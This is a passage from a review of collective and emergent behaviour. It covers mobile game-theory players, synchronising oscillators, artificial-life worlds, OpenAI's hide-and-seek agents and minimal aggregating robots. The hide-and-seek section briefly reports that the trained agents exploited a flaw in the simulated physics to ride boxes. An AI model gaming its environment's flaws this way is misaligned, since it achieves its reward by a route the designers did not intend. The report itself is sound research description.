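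Earlier models had already shown that three such species can coexist without moving. At low mobility they form large travelling spiral waves, while high mobility mixes the grid so thoroughly that no species has a refuge. The review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reports the same threshold, and also that the spirals disintegrate when the species compete fast enough. *Stochastic population dynamics in spatially extended predator-prey systems* (2017) likewise finds the spirals unstable above a critical rate of killing, so slow movement does not guarantee them.

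### Cooperation among players who wander

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the simplified payoffs that many simulations use, two cooperators score 1 each and two defectors score 0 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the cooperator scores 0 and the defector scores *b*, a number greater than 1 called the temptation to defect. If everyone plays everyone and copies whoever does better, defectors take over.

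In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May gave the players fixed places on a grid, and cooperators survived in clusters. Suppose each player plays its four nearest neighbours, and each cooperating neighbour gives a cooperator 1 point and a defector *b* = 1.4 points. A cooperator on the straight edge of a large cluster has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3. The defector facing it scores 1.4 and switches to cooperation. But a lone defector inside the cluster scores 4 × 1.4 = 5.6, and the cooperators around it, which score 3 each, start to defect. Clusters can therefore grow in one place and shrink in another, which allows both strategies to persist.

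One might expect movement to break up the clusters and ruin cooperation. Vainstein, Silva and Arenzon tested this in *Does mobility decrease cooperation?* (2007), using a grid of 10,000 sites, some of them empty. The players have no memory. Each one copies its most successful neighbour if that neighbour scored more than it did. It also picks one of the four adjacent sites at random and, if that site is empty, moves there with a fixed probability.

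Meloni, Buscarino and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of mobility in a population of Prisoner's Dilemma players*, placed 1,000 players on a plane instead of a grid. The players moved at a constant speed, chose a new random direction each round, and played everyone within a distance of 1. After each round, each player compared its score with that of one random neighbour. The further ahead the neighbour was, the more likely the player was to copy the neighbour's strategy.

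| Model | *b* | Density | Effect of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vainstein and colleagues, players copy and then hop | 1.4 | 70% of sites | Cooperators survive up to a hopping probability of about 0.33 and die out above it |
| The same | 1.4 | 90% of sites | Cooperators survive at every hopping probability, but become rarer as it rises |
| Vainstein and colleagues, players hop and then copy | 1.4 | 24% of sites | Defectors take over when hopping is rare, cooperators when it is frequent |
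| The same | 1.4 | 80% of sites | Cooperation falls as hopping increases |
| Meloni and colleagues | 1.1 | 1.3 players per unit of area | Everyone cooperates at low speed, nobody above about 0.05 per round |

A little movement often increased cooperation. When players copied before hopping, a hopping probability of 0.1 produced more cooperation than immobility over a broad range of densities, with the most cooperation when about 75 per cent of sites were full. Among fixed players, empty sites hold the borders between cooperators and defectors in place. Slight movement frees these borders, so clusters of cooperators can grow. Players who always hopped when they could cooperated less than fixed players at every density. In sparse populations, any movement eliminated cooperation, because small groups of cooperators survive only as long as no defector reaches them.

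The order of the steps also mattered. If a cooperator moves after playing but before copying, it may no longer be next to the defector that just exploited it, in which case it does not copy that defector's higher-scoring strategy. With this order, cooperators could take over the whole population at some densities, and they did better than when players could not move, except when the grid was nearly full.

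On the plane, fixed players could keep a mixture of strategies, but players that moved at all always ended up all cooperating or all defecting. At a speed of 0.01, cooperation did best at densities of 0.9 to 3 players per unit of area, which gave each player about three to nine neighbours. In sparser populations, cooperators could not form clusters. At a density of about 7, each player had about 22 neighbours, and defectors always won because conditions were close to everyone playing everyone.

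Meloni and colleagues also explain the harm from speed by saying that players who move too fast may meet a completely different set of opponents each round. But cooperation vanished at much lower speeds. Above a speed of about 0.1, it never survived at any temptation *b* they tried. A player that takes steps of 0.05 in random directions needs about 400 rounds to drift a distance of 1, since the typical distance grows as the square root of the number of steps, so gradual mixing seems to be enough to end cooperation. Even slow players stopped cooperating once *b* reached about 1.3.

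*Spatial social dilemmas* (2015) studied random movement more systematically and found that it can greatly increase cooperation under a wide range of conditions. Movement tends to break clusters apart, but it also keeps the population from freezing into a state where no agent changes strategy. Which effect is stronger depends partly on density.

Players that choose where to go can do better than players that move at random. In a 2009 model by Dirk Helbing and Wenjian Yu, players moved to nearby empty sites where they expected to score more. The review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) reports that cooperation prevailed in this model over a large range of payoffs under three kinds of noise. The result does not isolate the effect of mobility, because these players also compare sites before moving, which random walkers cannot do. Under a simpler rule, players leave after a defector exploits them.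 Wu, Fu and Wang found in *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2011) that this rule stabilised cooperation under many conditions, especially when players completed many rounds before updating their strategies.

Defectors can move as well. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki, 2013), mobility evolved together with cooperation, and cooperation survived as cooperators kept fleeing and defectors kept chasing them. *Motion of influential players can support cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) simulates a population in which some players are much more influential than others. An influential cooperator gains when its followers start to cooperate too, but loses this benefit if it moves so fast that it leaves them behind. When these players' influence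 was strong enough, cooperation was greatest at an intermediate rate of movement, and it always disappeared above some threshold rate.

### Clocks that come into step

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a flashing firefly or a cell whose genes switch on and off regularly. Oscillators synchronise when each adjusts its timing to its neighbours'. If they stay in place, nearby ones soon synchronise, but distant groups can take a long time to synchronise with each other. Moving oscillators carry their timing to new neighbours. Levis, Pagonabarraga and Díaz-Guilera (2016), in *Synchronization in dynamical networks of locally coupled self-propelled oscillators*, confirmed that self-propulsion speeds up synchronisation when the oscillators interact only by adjusting their timing.

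The agreement among oscillators spreads through growing patches, much as patches of aligned arrows grow in the XY model after sudden cooling. This similarity suggests that movement brings agreement sooner here without necessarily making a more lasting kind of agreement possible. Movement stabilises order in a flock because birds travel in the direction they agree on, whereas an oscillator's timing does not affect which way it moves.

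The benefit of movement depends on how fast agents move compared with how fast they influence one another. Fujiwara, Kurths and Díaz-Guilera (2010), in *Synchronization in networks of mobile oscillators*, modelled agents that carry wireless devices and adjust their timing to others within range. If agents change neighbours much faster than neighbours synchronise, one can treat the network as an average of the connections that form over time. When the two speeds are similar, synchronisation can take longer than this approximation predicts.

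Cells near the tail of a developing vertebrate embryo are oscillators of this kind. They switch certain genes on and off in a rhythm that sets the timing of the body segments, and they signal to one another by direct contact. In 2010 Koichiro Uriu and colleagues proposed that the cells' movement helps them synchronise quickly. *Optimal cellular mobility for synchronization* (2012) added the realistic assumption that a cell needs time to restore contact with its neighbours after moving. With this delay, synchronisation was best at an intermediate rate of movement, and above a critical rate movement destroyed it. A cell that moves too often has little time to exchange signals before it moves again.

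*A framework for quantification and physical modeling of cell mixing* measured how cells change neighbours in zebrafish embryos and reproduced that movement in a simulation. Simulated oscillators synchronised better with mixing at the measured rate, so real cells may move fast enough to benefit. Other tissues, such as the developing fly wing and the vertebrate hindbrain, need a sharp boundary between two kinds of cell. Mixing blurs those boundaries, and the embryo has mechanisms that restrict it there.

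## Artificial life experiments with evolving agents and their environments

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1969) describes an ant walking home across a windblown beach. It climbs dunes at an angle and goes round pebbles, leaving a winding track. A friend shown a sketch of the track might take it for the path of a skier on a rocky slope. The ant knows roughly where home is but cannot see far ahead, so it deals with each obstacle when it gets there. Simon concludes that most of the track's complexity comes from the beach, and that the ant, "viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple".

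This hypothesis holds if a few rules can account for the ant's track, however complex the cells and molecules that carry them out. Another small creature with the same home might well take a similar route, so the track is also poor evidence of the ant's abilities. Simon extended the hypothesis to human thinking, but only after counting a person's memory as part of the environment. That definition places much of the difference between a person and an ant outside the person.

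Artificial life researchers use evolution to find out how much ability agents need in a given environment. They build simulated worlds in which agents make slightly altered copies of themselves, so abilities that help agents survive spread. The researchers can then change the world and see whether other abilities evolve. They usually still set an upper limit on the agents' abilities, for example by capping the size of each agent's neural network, and the agents' behaviour evolves within that limit.

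### Programs that copy themselves

Evolution needs something that can copy itself. In Tierra, an early artificial life system, programs competed for memory and computing time, and some became parasites on others. But Cotler and colleagues point out that the biologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program by hand. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) tested whether self-copying programs could arise from random ones.

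One experiment starts with a simulated "soup" of 131,072 (2¹⁷) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two pointers along the string, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control a loop. The other values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte string, runs it for up to 8,192 steps and splits it again. Instructions and data share the same string, so programs can rewrite themselves and each other. The programs have no bodies, and nothing scores or rewards them.

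In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-replicators filled the soup within 16,000 epochs. These programs write copies of themselves over whatever they meet. One that the researchers examined uses a short loop. Each pass moves the write pointer left, copies one byte and moves the read pointer right. The copy comes out backwards, but the working part of the program reads the same in both directions, so the copy works too.

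The researchers then varied the starting soup, the length of the run and the rate of random mutation, which normally altered about one byte in 4,000 per epoch.

| Version | Runs in which self-replicators took over |
|---|---|
| Random start, mutation, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| The same, without mutation and with a fixed schedule of pairings | about 50% |
| Random start, only 128 epochs | 3 in 1,000 |
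| Random start plus one hand-written self-replicator, 128 epochs | 22% |

The researchers used the 128-epoch runs to check whether the random starting soups already contained self-replicators. A self-replicator present from the start takes over in about a fifth of runs, so 3 takeovers in 1,000 suggest that at most about 14 soups in 1,000 contained one, far too few to explain 40 per cent. Self-replicators also arose without mutation. The researchers concluded that they arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

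A later experiment corrected this conclusion. The 2024 work could recognise self-replicators only after they had spread, because a soup full of copies compresses into a much smaller file. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), who included two members of the original team, built a detector for single programs in *BFF*. It runs a program next to random bytes for five generations, repeats this several times, and checks whether most of the program survives. This let them compare the soup with programs produced by chance alone.

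| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the favoured half | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart. Generating programs at random therefore finds self-replicators faster than interaction does, if the mix of bytes suits the task. The researchers chose that mix using their knowledge of which bytes are instructions. They also tried mutating existing programs, changing one byte in a hundred per round. This took 440 million tests when all byte values were equally likely, far more than interaction needed, and about 1 million with the best mix.

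Programs need to interact for self-replicators to spread, because a process that alters each program separately cannot fill a soup of programs with copies. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far copied pieces could combine into longer ones, self-replicators still appeared but did not take over the soup, so the collective pattern did not form.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also gave 32,400 programs fixed places on a grid of 240 by 135, where each could interact only with programs up to two cells away in each direction. Self-replicators still arose, so the programs did not need to mix freely. In a mixed soup, the number of copies can at best double every epoch, so a self-replicator needs at least 17 epochs to fill 131,072 places. On the grid, copies advance at most two cells per epoch, so a self-replicator in the centre needs at least 60 epochs to reach the farthest edges. This slower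 spread lets different self-replicators coexist and compete, much as low mobility kept all three species alive in the rock-paper-scissors model.

Of the languages the researchers tried, only the simplest, SUBLEQ, failed to produce self-replicators from random programs, even after billions of executions. Its single instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less, but SUBLEQ can still carry out any computation. A hand-written self-replicator often took over when the researchers added it. The shortest they could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. In their version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs.

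The researchers think the length of the shortest self-replicator matters a great deal, though it probably isn't the only factor. That length depends on the instruction set, which is analogous to chemistry in living things. All the languages that succeeded had an easy way to copy or store data, while SUBLEQ can only subtract.

### Foragers on a simulated beach

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes evolving agents that have bodies and live in a landscape with a limited food supply. The largest world had more than a million cells and supported over 60,000 agents. Each agent needs water, energy and biomass, which it uses to make offspring. It can turn, step forward, eat, rest, reproduce and, in some runs, attack. A neural network with about 22,000 adjustable parameters and no memory chooses each action. The agents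 have no preset goal, and each child receives a slightly altered copy of its parent's network.

On a map of sea and beach, agents that wandered ashore often could not find their way back, and died there, leaving their biomass on the sand. In one typical run, this continued until the sea held too little biomass to support the population, which died out. When the agents had a compass, some began to walk inland, eat the biomass that earlier generations had left there, and return to the water. The researchers called this mining, and recorded it when the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran each combination four times.

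| World size | Agents at the start | Runs with mining, compass | Runs with mining, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Without a compass, every population in the four smaller worlds died out within 2 million steps.

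How much the compass helped depended on the landscape. On an island, where any straight path ends at the sea, mining appeared in three of four runs even without a compass. Around a lake, it appeared in two of four runs with a compass and two of four without. A sense that is nearly indispensable for a behaviour in one landscape can therefore make little difference to it in another.

The network size that agents needed also depended on the size of their world. On a beach of 256 by 256 cells, every population with the smallest network (about 8,000 parameters) died out, as did half of those with the largest (about 78,000), while networks in between did well. On a beach with four times the area, populations with the smallest and the largest networks both mined consistently. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that good solutions are rare among small networks, that large networks give evolution more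 possibilities to search, and that a bigger population tries more mutations at once. The steering model of Manrique and colleagues also favoured an intermediate capacity. On the beach, though, extra capacity seems to have hurt because good parameter values were harder to find, and a larger environment removed the harm. Each result comes from only four runs, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

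Mining appeared more reliably in large worlds than in small ones with the same total area. It appeared in all four worlds of 512 by 512 cells but unreliably in the 64 worlds of 128 by 128, where many populations died out first. On a beach of 256 by 256 cells, the initial number of agents made no clear difference. Populations that started with between 128 and 8,192 agents soon settled to a similar size, which the food supply determined. Starting with more biomass made mining more common and extinction rarer.

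Experiments in all-sea worlds compared agents that could see a patch of 7 by 7 cells with blind agents, which had only a compass and a sense of what lay in their own cell. In the largest world, sighted populations averaged about 63,000 and blind ones about 23,000. Sighted agents moved less, ate more and attacked less often, but they killed a neighbour in about 73 per cent of attacks, against 24 per cent for blind agents. Seeing a 3 by 3 patch was hardly better than blindness, and seeing a 9 by 9 patch was no better than seeing 7 by 7, perhaps because an agent without memory can do little with distant information.

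Bejjani and colleagues call such behaviours emergent because nobody programmed or rewarded them, whereas a flock is emergent because it is a property of the group. A single agent can walk inland and back, so its trip is not emergent in the second sense, but the cycle of biomass around it is. Agents that die on land leave biomass there, which makes the sea poorer and feeds any agents able to reach it. No agent plans this, and the piles on land are a record of past activity, much like the scent trails that ants follow.

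### Rich controllers with simple outputs

Bejjani and colleagues judged their agents by their behaviour, while Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha (2026) examined the evolved networks themselves in *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*. They simulated 100 agents moving at constant speed on a square whose opposite edges join. Each agent senses the positions of its nearest neighbours within its field of view, and a network with a single hidden layer of eight neurons turns these positions into a change of direction. The agents that stayed closest to their neighbours had the most offspring, but there was no reward for heading in the same direction.

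The researchers ran 3,024 simulations, one for each combination of field of view, maximum turn, number of neighbours and noise. Some groups formed long streams, some formed round clusters, and others spread out evenly. Patterns varied most when agents responded to six neighbours and when noise was low but not at its minimum.

Two measurements describe each controller. The first is the complexity of its hidden layer, which is low if the neurons always respond the same way or respond in every possible way equally often, and high if their activity is varied but structured. The second is how well a weighted sum of the neighbours' positions predicts the agent's turn.

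The groups with the most order had controllers with more complex hidden layers and outputs closer to linear. Giardini and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 1 if two quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Hidden-layer complexity had a correlation of about 0.66 with order, both among neighbours and across the whole group. The output's departure from a linear formula had a correlation of −0.81 with order among neighbours. After the researchers controlled for the other measurements, the output's departure from linearity was related only to order among neighbours, and hidden-layer complexity mainly to the coherence of the whole group.

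This complicates the idea that simple agents produce order. A rule fitted to the movements of the most orderly agents would be close to a weighted sum, about as simple as a boid's rule, so an observer could easily conclude that the agents were simple inside. But as Simon cautioned about the ant, an agent whose behaviour can be described simply may still be complicated inside.

Comparing evolved networks with random, unevolved ones showed what evolution contributed. In the random networks, more linear outputs still went with more order, so the simulated environment favours simple steering even before any adaptation. Hidden-layer complexity was no longer linked to order, so that link depends on evolution and is not just a by-product of how the networks are built.

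Every controller had eight hidden neurons, so the experiment compares how agents used the same capacity and does not show that agents need to be internally complex. Giardini and colleagues also say they cannot tell the direction of influence between the controllers and the group. The reward depends on where an agent's neighbours are, so the controllers shape the group while the group affects which controllers survive.

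### Hide-and-seek and movable objects

Agents can also adapt by learning. In an influential OpenAI study, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated physical space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents got no reward for touching objects, but over hundreds of millions of games they went through six stages of strategy.

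1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. Hiders pushed boxes together, locked them in place and hid behind them.
3. Seekers dragged ramps to the shelters and jumped in.
4. Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the space and locked them there before building.
5. Seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a loose box and rode the box to the shelter.
6. Hiders locked every box before building.

Every stage after the opening chase depended on movable objects, and walls mattered as well. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even with one hider and one seeker. Without walls, teams of one to three reached four stages, and a single pair reached only two, in which the hider ran away and used a box as a portable shield. The surroundings therefore made more difference than the number of players in these tests. Each team also changed strategy in response to the other, so opponents were part of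 the environment that drove learning.

These agents were far from minimal, with memory and networks of about 1.6 million parameters, roughly seventy times as many as the beach foragers had. Box riding appeared only after about 380 million games, and training never succeeded with the smallest batches of experience that the researchers tried.

Baker and colleagues wrote that the game was unlikely to go beyond six stages. Other projects did without its fixed teams and goal, and Bejjani and colleagues describe two of them. Neural MMO, also from 2019, put up to 128 agents in a shared world and rewarded them only for surviving. In JaxLife, from 2024, up to 256 agents could evolve to gather resources and use programmable robots. Bejjani and colleagues' own world has a larger population, with tens of thousands of agents that are born and die and receive no reward, but it has no boxes or ramps.

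### Conditions for evolution that keeps producing novelty

Hide-and-seek ran out of strategies, whereas life on Earth has produced new forms for billions of years. Researchers call an evolutionary process open-ended if it keeps producing novelty indefinitely. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, proposed four conditions for it:

1. Individuals must meet some demanding minimum standard before they can reproduce, and the initial individual must already meet it. On Earth the standard is having a working reproductive system.
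2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the standard, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no built-in limit.

Two of these conditions concern the agents' abilities. An agent that chooses where to interact needs senses and some control over its actions, and the fourth condition requires that agents be able to become more complex. Agents may start simple, but the hypothesis predicts that a world that keeps them simple will eventually stop producing novelty. Competition is not one of the conditions. Soros and Stanley thought any agent that meets the standard could be allowed to reproduce.

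Chromaria is an artificial world built to test the list. Its creatures have evolving shapes, colours and neural networks, and each is born in the centre of a coloured landscape. A creature gets one chance to settle, and succeeds if its colours are close enough to those it senses around it. It then stays there for good and has offspring. Its body adds colour to the landscape, so later creatures can settle in places where none could before. The first creature had to be able to settle already, so it came from a separate search.

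The 2014 experiment tested only the condition about new opportunities. In the control worlds, creatures could not sense one another, so they could settle only by matching the original background. For each of two starting creatures, Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five control worlds, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. Normal worlds filled with new colours and settlements, while control worlds did not spread beyond their initial state. The variance of the creatures' positions, which measured how diverse their journeys were, was about 3.4 times as high in the normal worlds as in the control worlds for one starting creature and 2.5 times as high for the other.

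The result supports the condition, at least for Chromaria. But the control also took away a sense, so it changed both what the creatures could perceive and what their world could offer. An experiment of 50,000 reproductions can show that one world stagnates sooner than another, but not that either would go on evolving for ever. Soros and Stanley claimed only to have seen the beginnings of open-ended evolution.

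Later work on the list continued to use Chromaria. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) found that the outcome is sensitive to how strict the minimal criterion is, which is easy to miss in worlds where the criterion is only implicit. In *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) described further experiments on these conditions and remarked that the field still had no empirically validated theory of what open-ended evolution requires.

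### Worlds that the experimenter builds

Simon did not design the beach in his example of the ant. In a simulated world, one team usually designs both the environment and the agents, so it can make almost any ability necessary by building an environment that demands it. In Bejjani and colleagues' simulation, a compass is nearly essential because water lies in one direction and agents that lose their way die. The finding is sound for that environment, but learning how many real environments resemble it requires studying real environments rather than running the simulation again.

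Unintended features of an environment can matter as much as designed ones. Seekers could ride boxes because the simulated physics let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Two of the six stages, box riding and the defence against it, depended on this quirk. Baker and colleagues found their agents very good at exploiting such inaccuracies.

A soup of programs that stays random for billions of steps might have needed a different instruction set, more time or a larger population, just as some networks needed a larger beach world. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by varying the world as well as the agents, for example with random walls and different coastlines, but they still choose the range of variation. Engineers use similar evolutionary searches to find controllers for physical robots, which then have to work with floors and sensors that differ somewhat from the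 simulated ones.

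## Experiments with physical robots

Physical robots collide, slip and misread their sensors, so experiments with them test whether a collective behaviour survives conditions that simulations leave out. Engineers can also test simplicity directly by removing a robot's memory, arithmetic and most of its senses and seeing what a group of such robots can still do.

### Gathering with one bit of information

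Aggregation means gathering scattered robots into one compact cluster. Most methods require each robot to measure the distance or angle to its neighbours, or to estimate the size of a nearby group. Gauci, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, used robots with only one sensor each. The sensor points straight ahead and gives one bit of information, which is whether another robot is in its line of sight. The robots store nothing, perform no arithmetic and have no identifying numbers.

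With two possible readings and no memory, a robot can have only two behaviours. Each consists of a speed for the left wheel and a speed for the right, so four numbers between −1 (full speed backwards) and 1 (full speed forwards) describe any possible controller. The researchers tried 21 values for each number, which makes 21⁴ = 194,481 controllers, and simulated every one 100 times with ten robots. The best was (−0.7, −1, 1, −1). On the e-puck, a wheeled robot 7.4 cm across, it has these effects:

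| Sensor reading | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot in view | −0.7 | −1 | Backs clockwise round a circle of radius 14.5 cm, taking about 8 seconds per lap |
| Robot in view | 1 | −1 | Spins clockwise on the spot, fast enough for a full turn in 1.25 seconds |

The robots gather because of the geometry of their movements, although neither movement heads towards another robot. The centre of a robot's circle lies to one side of it, and when the robot sees another and spins, the centre swings round with it. The robot can see another only from certain positions on the circle, and from those positions the swing always brings the centre closer to the other robot.

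Let *d* be the distance from the centre of the circle to a stationary robot, *R* the radius of the circle and *r* the radius of the stationary robot. Each sighting reduces *d*² by 4*Rr*, which for e-pucks is 4 × 14.45 × 3.7, or about 214 square centimetres. If the centre starts 50 cm away, ten sightings bring the robots together, which takes less than a minute and a half at one sighting per lap. Gauci and colleagues proved that a moving robot always reaches a stationary one, and that two moving robots always reach each other. The more obvious rule of driving straight at any visible robot did worse in their search.

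They then put 40 e-pucks in an arena of 4 by 2.25 metres and ran 30 trials of 15 minutes. In 27 trials all 40 robots ended in one cluster, and in two others one robot was left out. In the remaining trial the robots formed clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the researchers restarted them. On average, 98.6 per cent of the robots were in the largest cluster. In simulations with between 100 and 1,000 robots, every run ended in a single cluster.

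The robots usually formed several small clusters first, and these clusters then moved towards one another. A robot on the edge of a cluster backs away if it sees no other cluster. It often ends up elsewhere on the edge, where it may see another cluster and stay. As this repeats, the whole cluster moves slowly towards its neighbour. The robots have no rule for moving a cluster and cannot tell that they belong to one.

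### The price of doing without computation

Gauci and colleagues proved that if the sensor's range is limited, no controller of this kind can guarantee that the robots gather, even when they start in an unbroken chain with each one in range of the next. For each of the two sensor readings, a robot can stay still, spin, drive forwards or drive backwards, which gives 16 combinations. For each combination, the researchers found a starting arrangement from which the robots fail to gather. For example, robots might spin until they see another and then drive towards it. If three stand in a row, the middle one may see its right-hand neighbour first and drive off, leaving the third out of range and spinning for ever.

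The proof covers every possible rule, but only for robots with one bit of sensing and no memory. A robot that remembered where it had last seen a neighbour could go back and look for it.

In simulations with 100 robots scattered over a square of 10 by 10 metres, cutting the sensing range from 14 metres to about 4 made almost no difference. At 1.4 metres, the robots remained nearly as scattered as if they had never moved. The sensors on the real robots were reliable up to about 1.5 metres, a third of the diagonal of their arena.

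These robots depart from Parunak's advice to sense only what is nearby. They needed less computation, but only because they could see further. The environment also helped, because the arena had no obstacles to block a robot's view. The e-pucks are more complex than the rule they followed. Each has a colour camera and a processor, and the experiment used a strip of 15 pixels from the camera's image.

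### Stuck robots and useful noise

The proof that robots always meet covered only groups of two. In *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021), Daymude, Harasha and colleagues proved that every group of more than three robots has a starting arrangement from which it never gathers.

In the arrangement, pairs of robots stand back to back in a row, with gaps between the pairs. Every robot faces away from the row, so none sees another. Each robot therefore tries to back round its circle and pushes against its partner, but the two pushes cancel and neither robot moves. If the number of robots is odd, three of them stand back to back instead of two. The proof applies to every controller that backs clockwise when no robot is in view, so changing the speeds within that class would not help.

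The proof that a group can get stuck assumes that all the robots move identically and without error. Real e-pucks do not get stuck this way, because collisions and slipping upset the balance and let them push past one another. Noise therefore helps the group escape, whereas it destroys a glider in the Game of Life.

Too much noise was again harmful. In simulations with 10 to 100 robots, the time to gather rose only gradually when the sensor gave wrong readings up to 5 per cent of the time. At higher error rates, more and more runs failed to finish within the 300-second limit. Gauci and colleagues gave their simulated robots 1,800 seconds, and they tolerated error rates of up to about 30 per cent.

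Daymude and colleagues also built a version in which the robots move on a grid. Nothing slips on a grid, so the robots often got stuck. To free them, the researchers either let the sensor err at random or gave each robot a counter that made it turn on the spot after being blocked for a set number of steps. A counter is a form of memory, which the original robots lack. With 200 robots, the best error rate, about 22 per cent, brought the group together more than three times as fast as the best setting of the counter. Randomness helped more than a little memory here, although a robot could use memory in better ways than counting how long it has been stuck.

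Replacing the robots' line of sight with a cone of vision made them gather faster as long as the cone was narrower than about 30 degrees. In large groups, wide cones slowed gathering, because a robot that nearly always sees another spends nearly all its time spinning. The simulated predators that did best with a 90-degree view had a similar problem. But the robots in this test kept the wheel speeds that Gauci and colleagues had chosen for a line of sight, so the result shows what happens when vision widens and the rule stays the same.

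### Piles of objects

The same laboratory then studied robots that gather objects. In *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* (Gauci, Chen and colleagues, 2014), the sensor has three readings, for nothing, an object or another robot, so a controller consists of six wheel speeds, two for each reading. An evolutionary search in simulation found speeds that worked, and the researchers copied them unchanged to five e-pucks in an arena with 20 polystyrene cylinders. After ten minutes, the largest cluster held an average of 86.5 per cent of the cylinders over ten trials. The robots move to the outside of the scattered objects and circle them, nudging any object they touch slightly inwards.

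To find out whether robots need to recognise one another, the researchers also evolved controllers for robots that could not see other robots and for robots that saw them as objects. In simulations with 50 objects, robots that could tell robots from objects did best at every group size from 10 to 50. Those that mistook one another for objects did worse as their number grew, and a group of 40 did no better than robots that never moved. Telling robots from objects therefore improved the collective result without requiring memory or arithmetic, so the simplest robots that could do this task were not the best at it.

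The method also works with one robot, so the pile does not depend on robots interacting with one another. This limits what object clustering can show about collective behaviour. Extra robots speed up the work, but only to a point. The two better versions did best with 30 robots and worse with more.

An older experiment explains how a lone robot with no plan can finish such a task. Beckers, Holland and Deneubourg (1994), in *From Local Actions to Global Tasks*, scattered 81 small pucks on a regular grid in an arena 2.5 metres square. Their robots had a C-shaped gripper that scooped up pucks as they drove, and a switch that closed when the gripper was pushing three or more. They followed three rules:

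1. Drive straight ahead.
2. On meeting a wall or another robot, turn away through a random angle, keeping any pucks.
3. When the switch closes, reverse for one second, which leaves the pucks behind, and turn through a random angle.

Within about ten minutes the arena was full of small clusters. Over the next couple of hours the number of clusters fell, and eventually all 81 pucks lay in one. The robots could not communicate or distinguish a cluster of three from a cluster of thirty, so the experimenters were at first surprised that the large clusters outlasted the small ones.

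They explained it by the shape of the clusters. A robot can knock a puck loose only by clipping the edge of a cluster, and the strip where this happens gets no wider as the cluster grows. But a robot already pushing two pucks leaves them wherever it hits the cluster. A cluster with four times as many pucks is about twice as wide, so robots add pucks to it about twice as often but remove them no more often. Any difference in size therefore tends to grow until a single cluster remains.

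The pucks act as a memory outside the robots, which makes this a case of stigmergy. Deneubourg's simulated ants needed a short memory to recognise a pile, but these robots have only the switch, which responds to the pucks in front of them. The arrangement of pucks on the floor records the results of earlier moves. A single robot can succeed because it responds to the results of its own moves just as it would to those of another robot.

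The job got faster with up to three robots, but took longer with four or five. Beckers and colleagues counted encounters between robots to find out why. An encounter lasts about four seconds and occupies both robots, so 100 encounters take up 13 minutes of robot time. Over 20 minutes, four robots had about 100 more encounters than three did, which took up most of the 20 minutes of work that the fourth robot added. Two robots that met near a cluster could also destroy it as they turned away from each other. Each group size had only three runs, but the encounter counts support the explanation that encounters slowed the larger groups.

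The researchers could also influence where the cluster formed by changing the environment, without changing the robots' rules. When they placed a saucer in the arena, three robots built the final cluster around it in 126 minutes, slightly longer than they needed without it. When the arena held both a large plate and a saucer, most of the pucks gathered at the plate, which ended up on top of the cluster, while the robots slowly pushed the saucer towards it. Beckers and colleagues remarked that no simulation would have produced either of these events.

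### Units that cannot travel alone

The robots covered so far all drive themselves around. *Particle robotics based on statistical mechanics of loosely coupled components* (Li, Batra and colleagues, 2019) describes robots that cannot. Each "particle" is a disc that can only expand, from 15.5 to 23.5 cm across, and contract again. Loose magnets round the rim make neighbouring discs stick together. A single particle stays where it is, and a pair pulses in place. If the particles in a larger group pulse at random times, the group wanders without direction.

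The group travels when the pulses follow a pattern. Each particle has a light sensor and delays its expansion by an amount that depends on how brightly it is lit. Particles at different distances from a lamp therefore expand at different times, which sends a wave of expansion through the group. As the wave passes, the particles push and pull one another, moving the centre of the group slightly towards the lamp. A group of about ten moves at roughly 1.2 millimetres per second. The physical groups, of up to two dozen particles, also carried an object and moved around obstacles.

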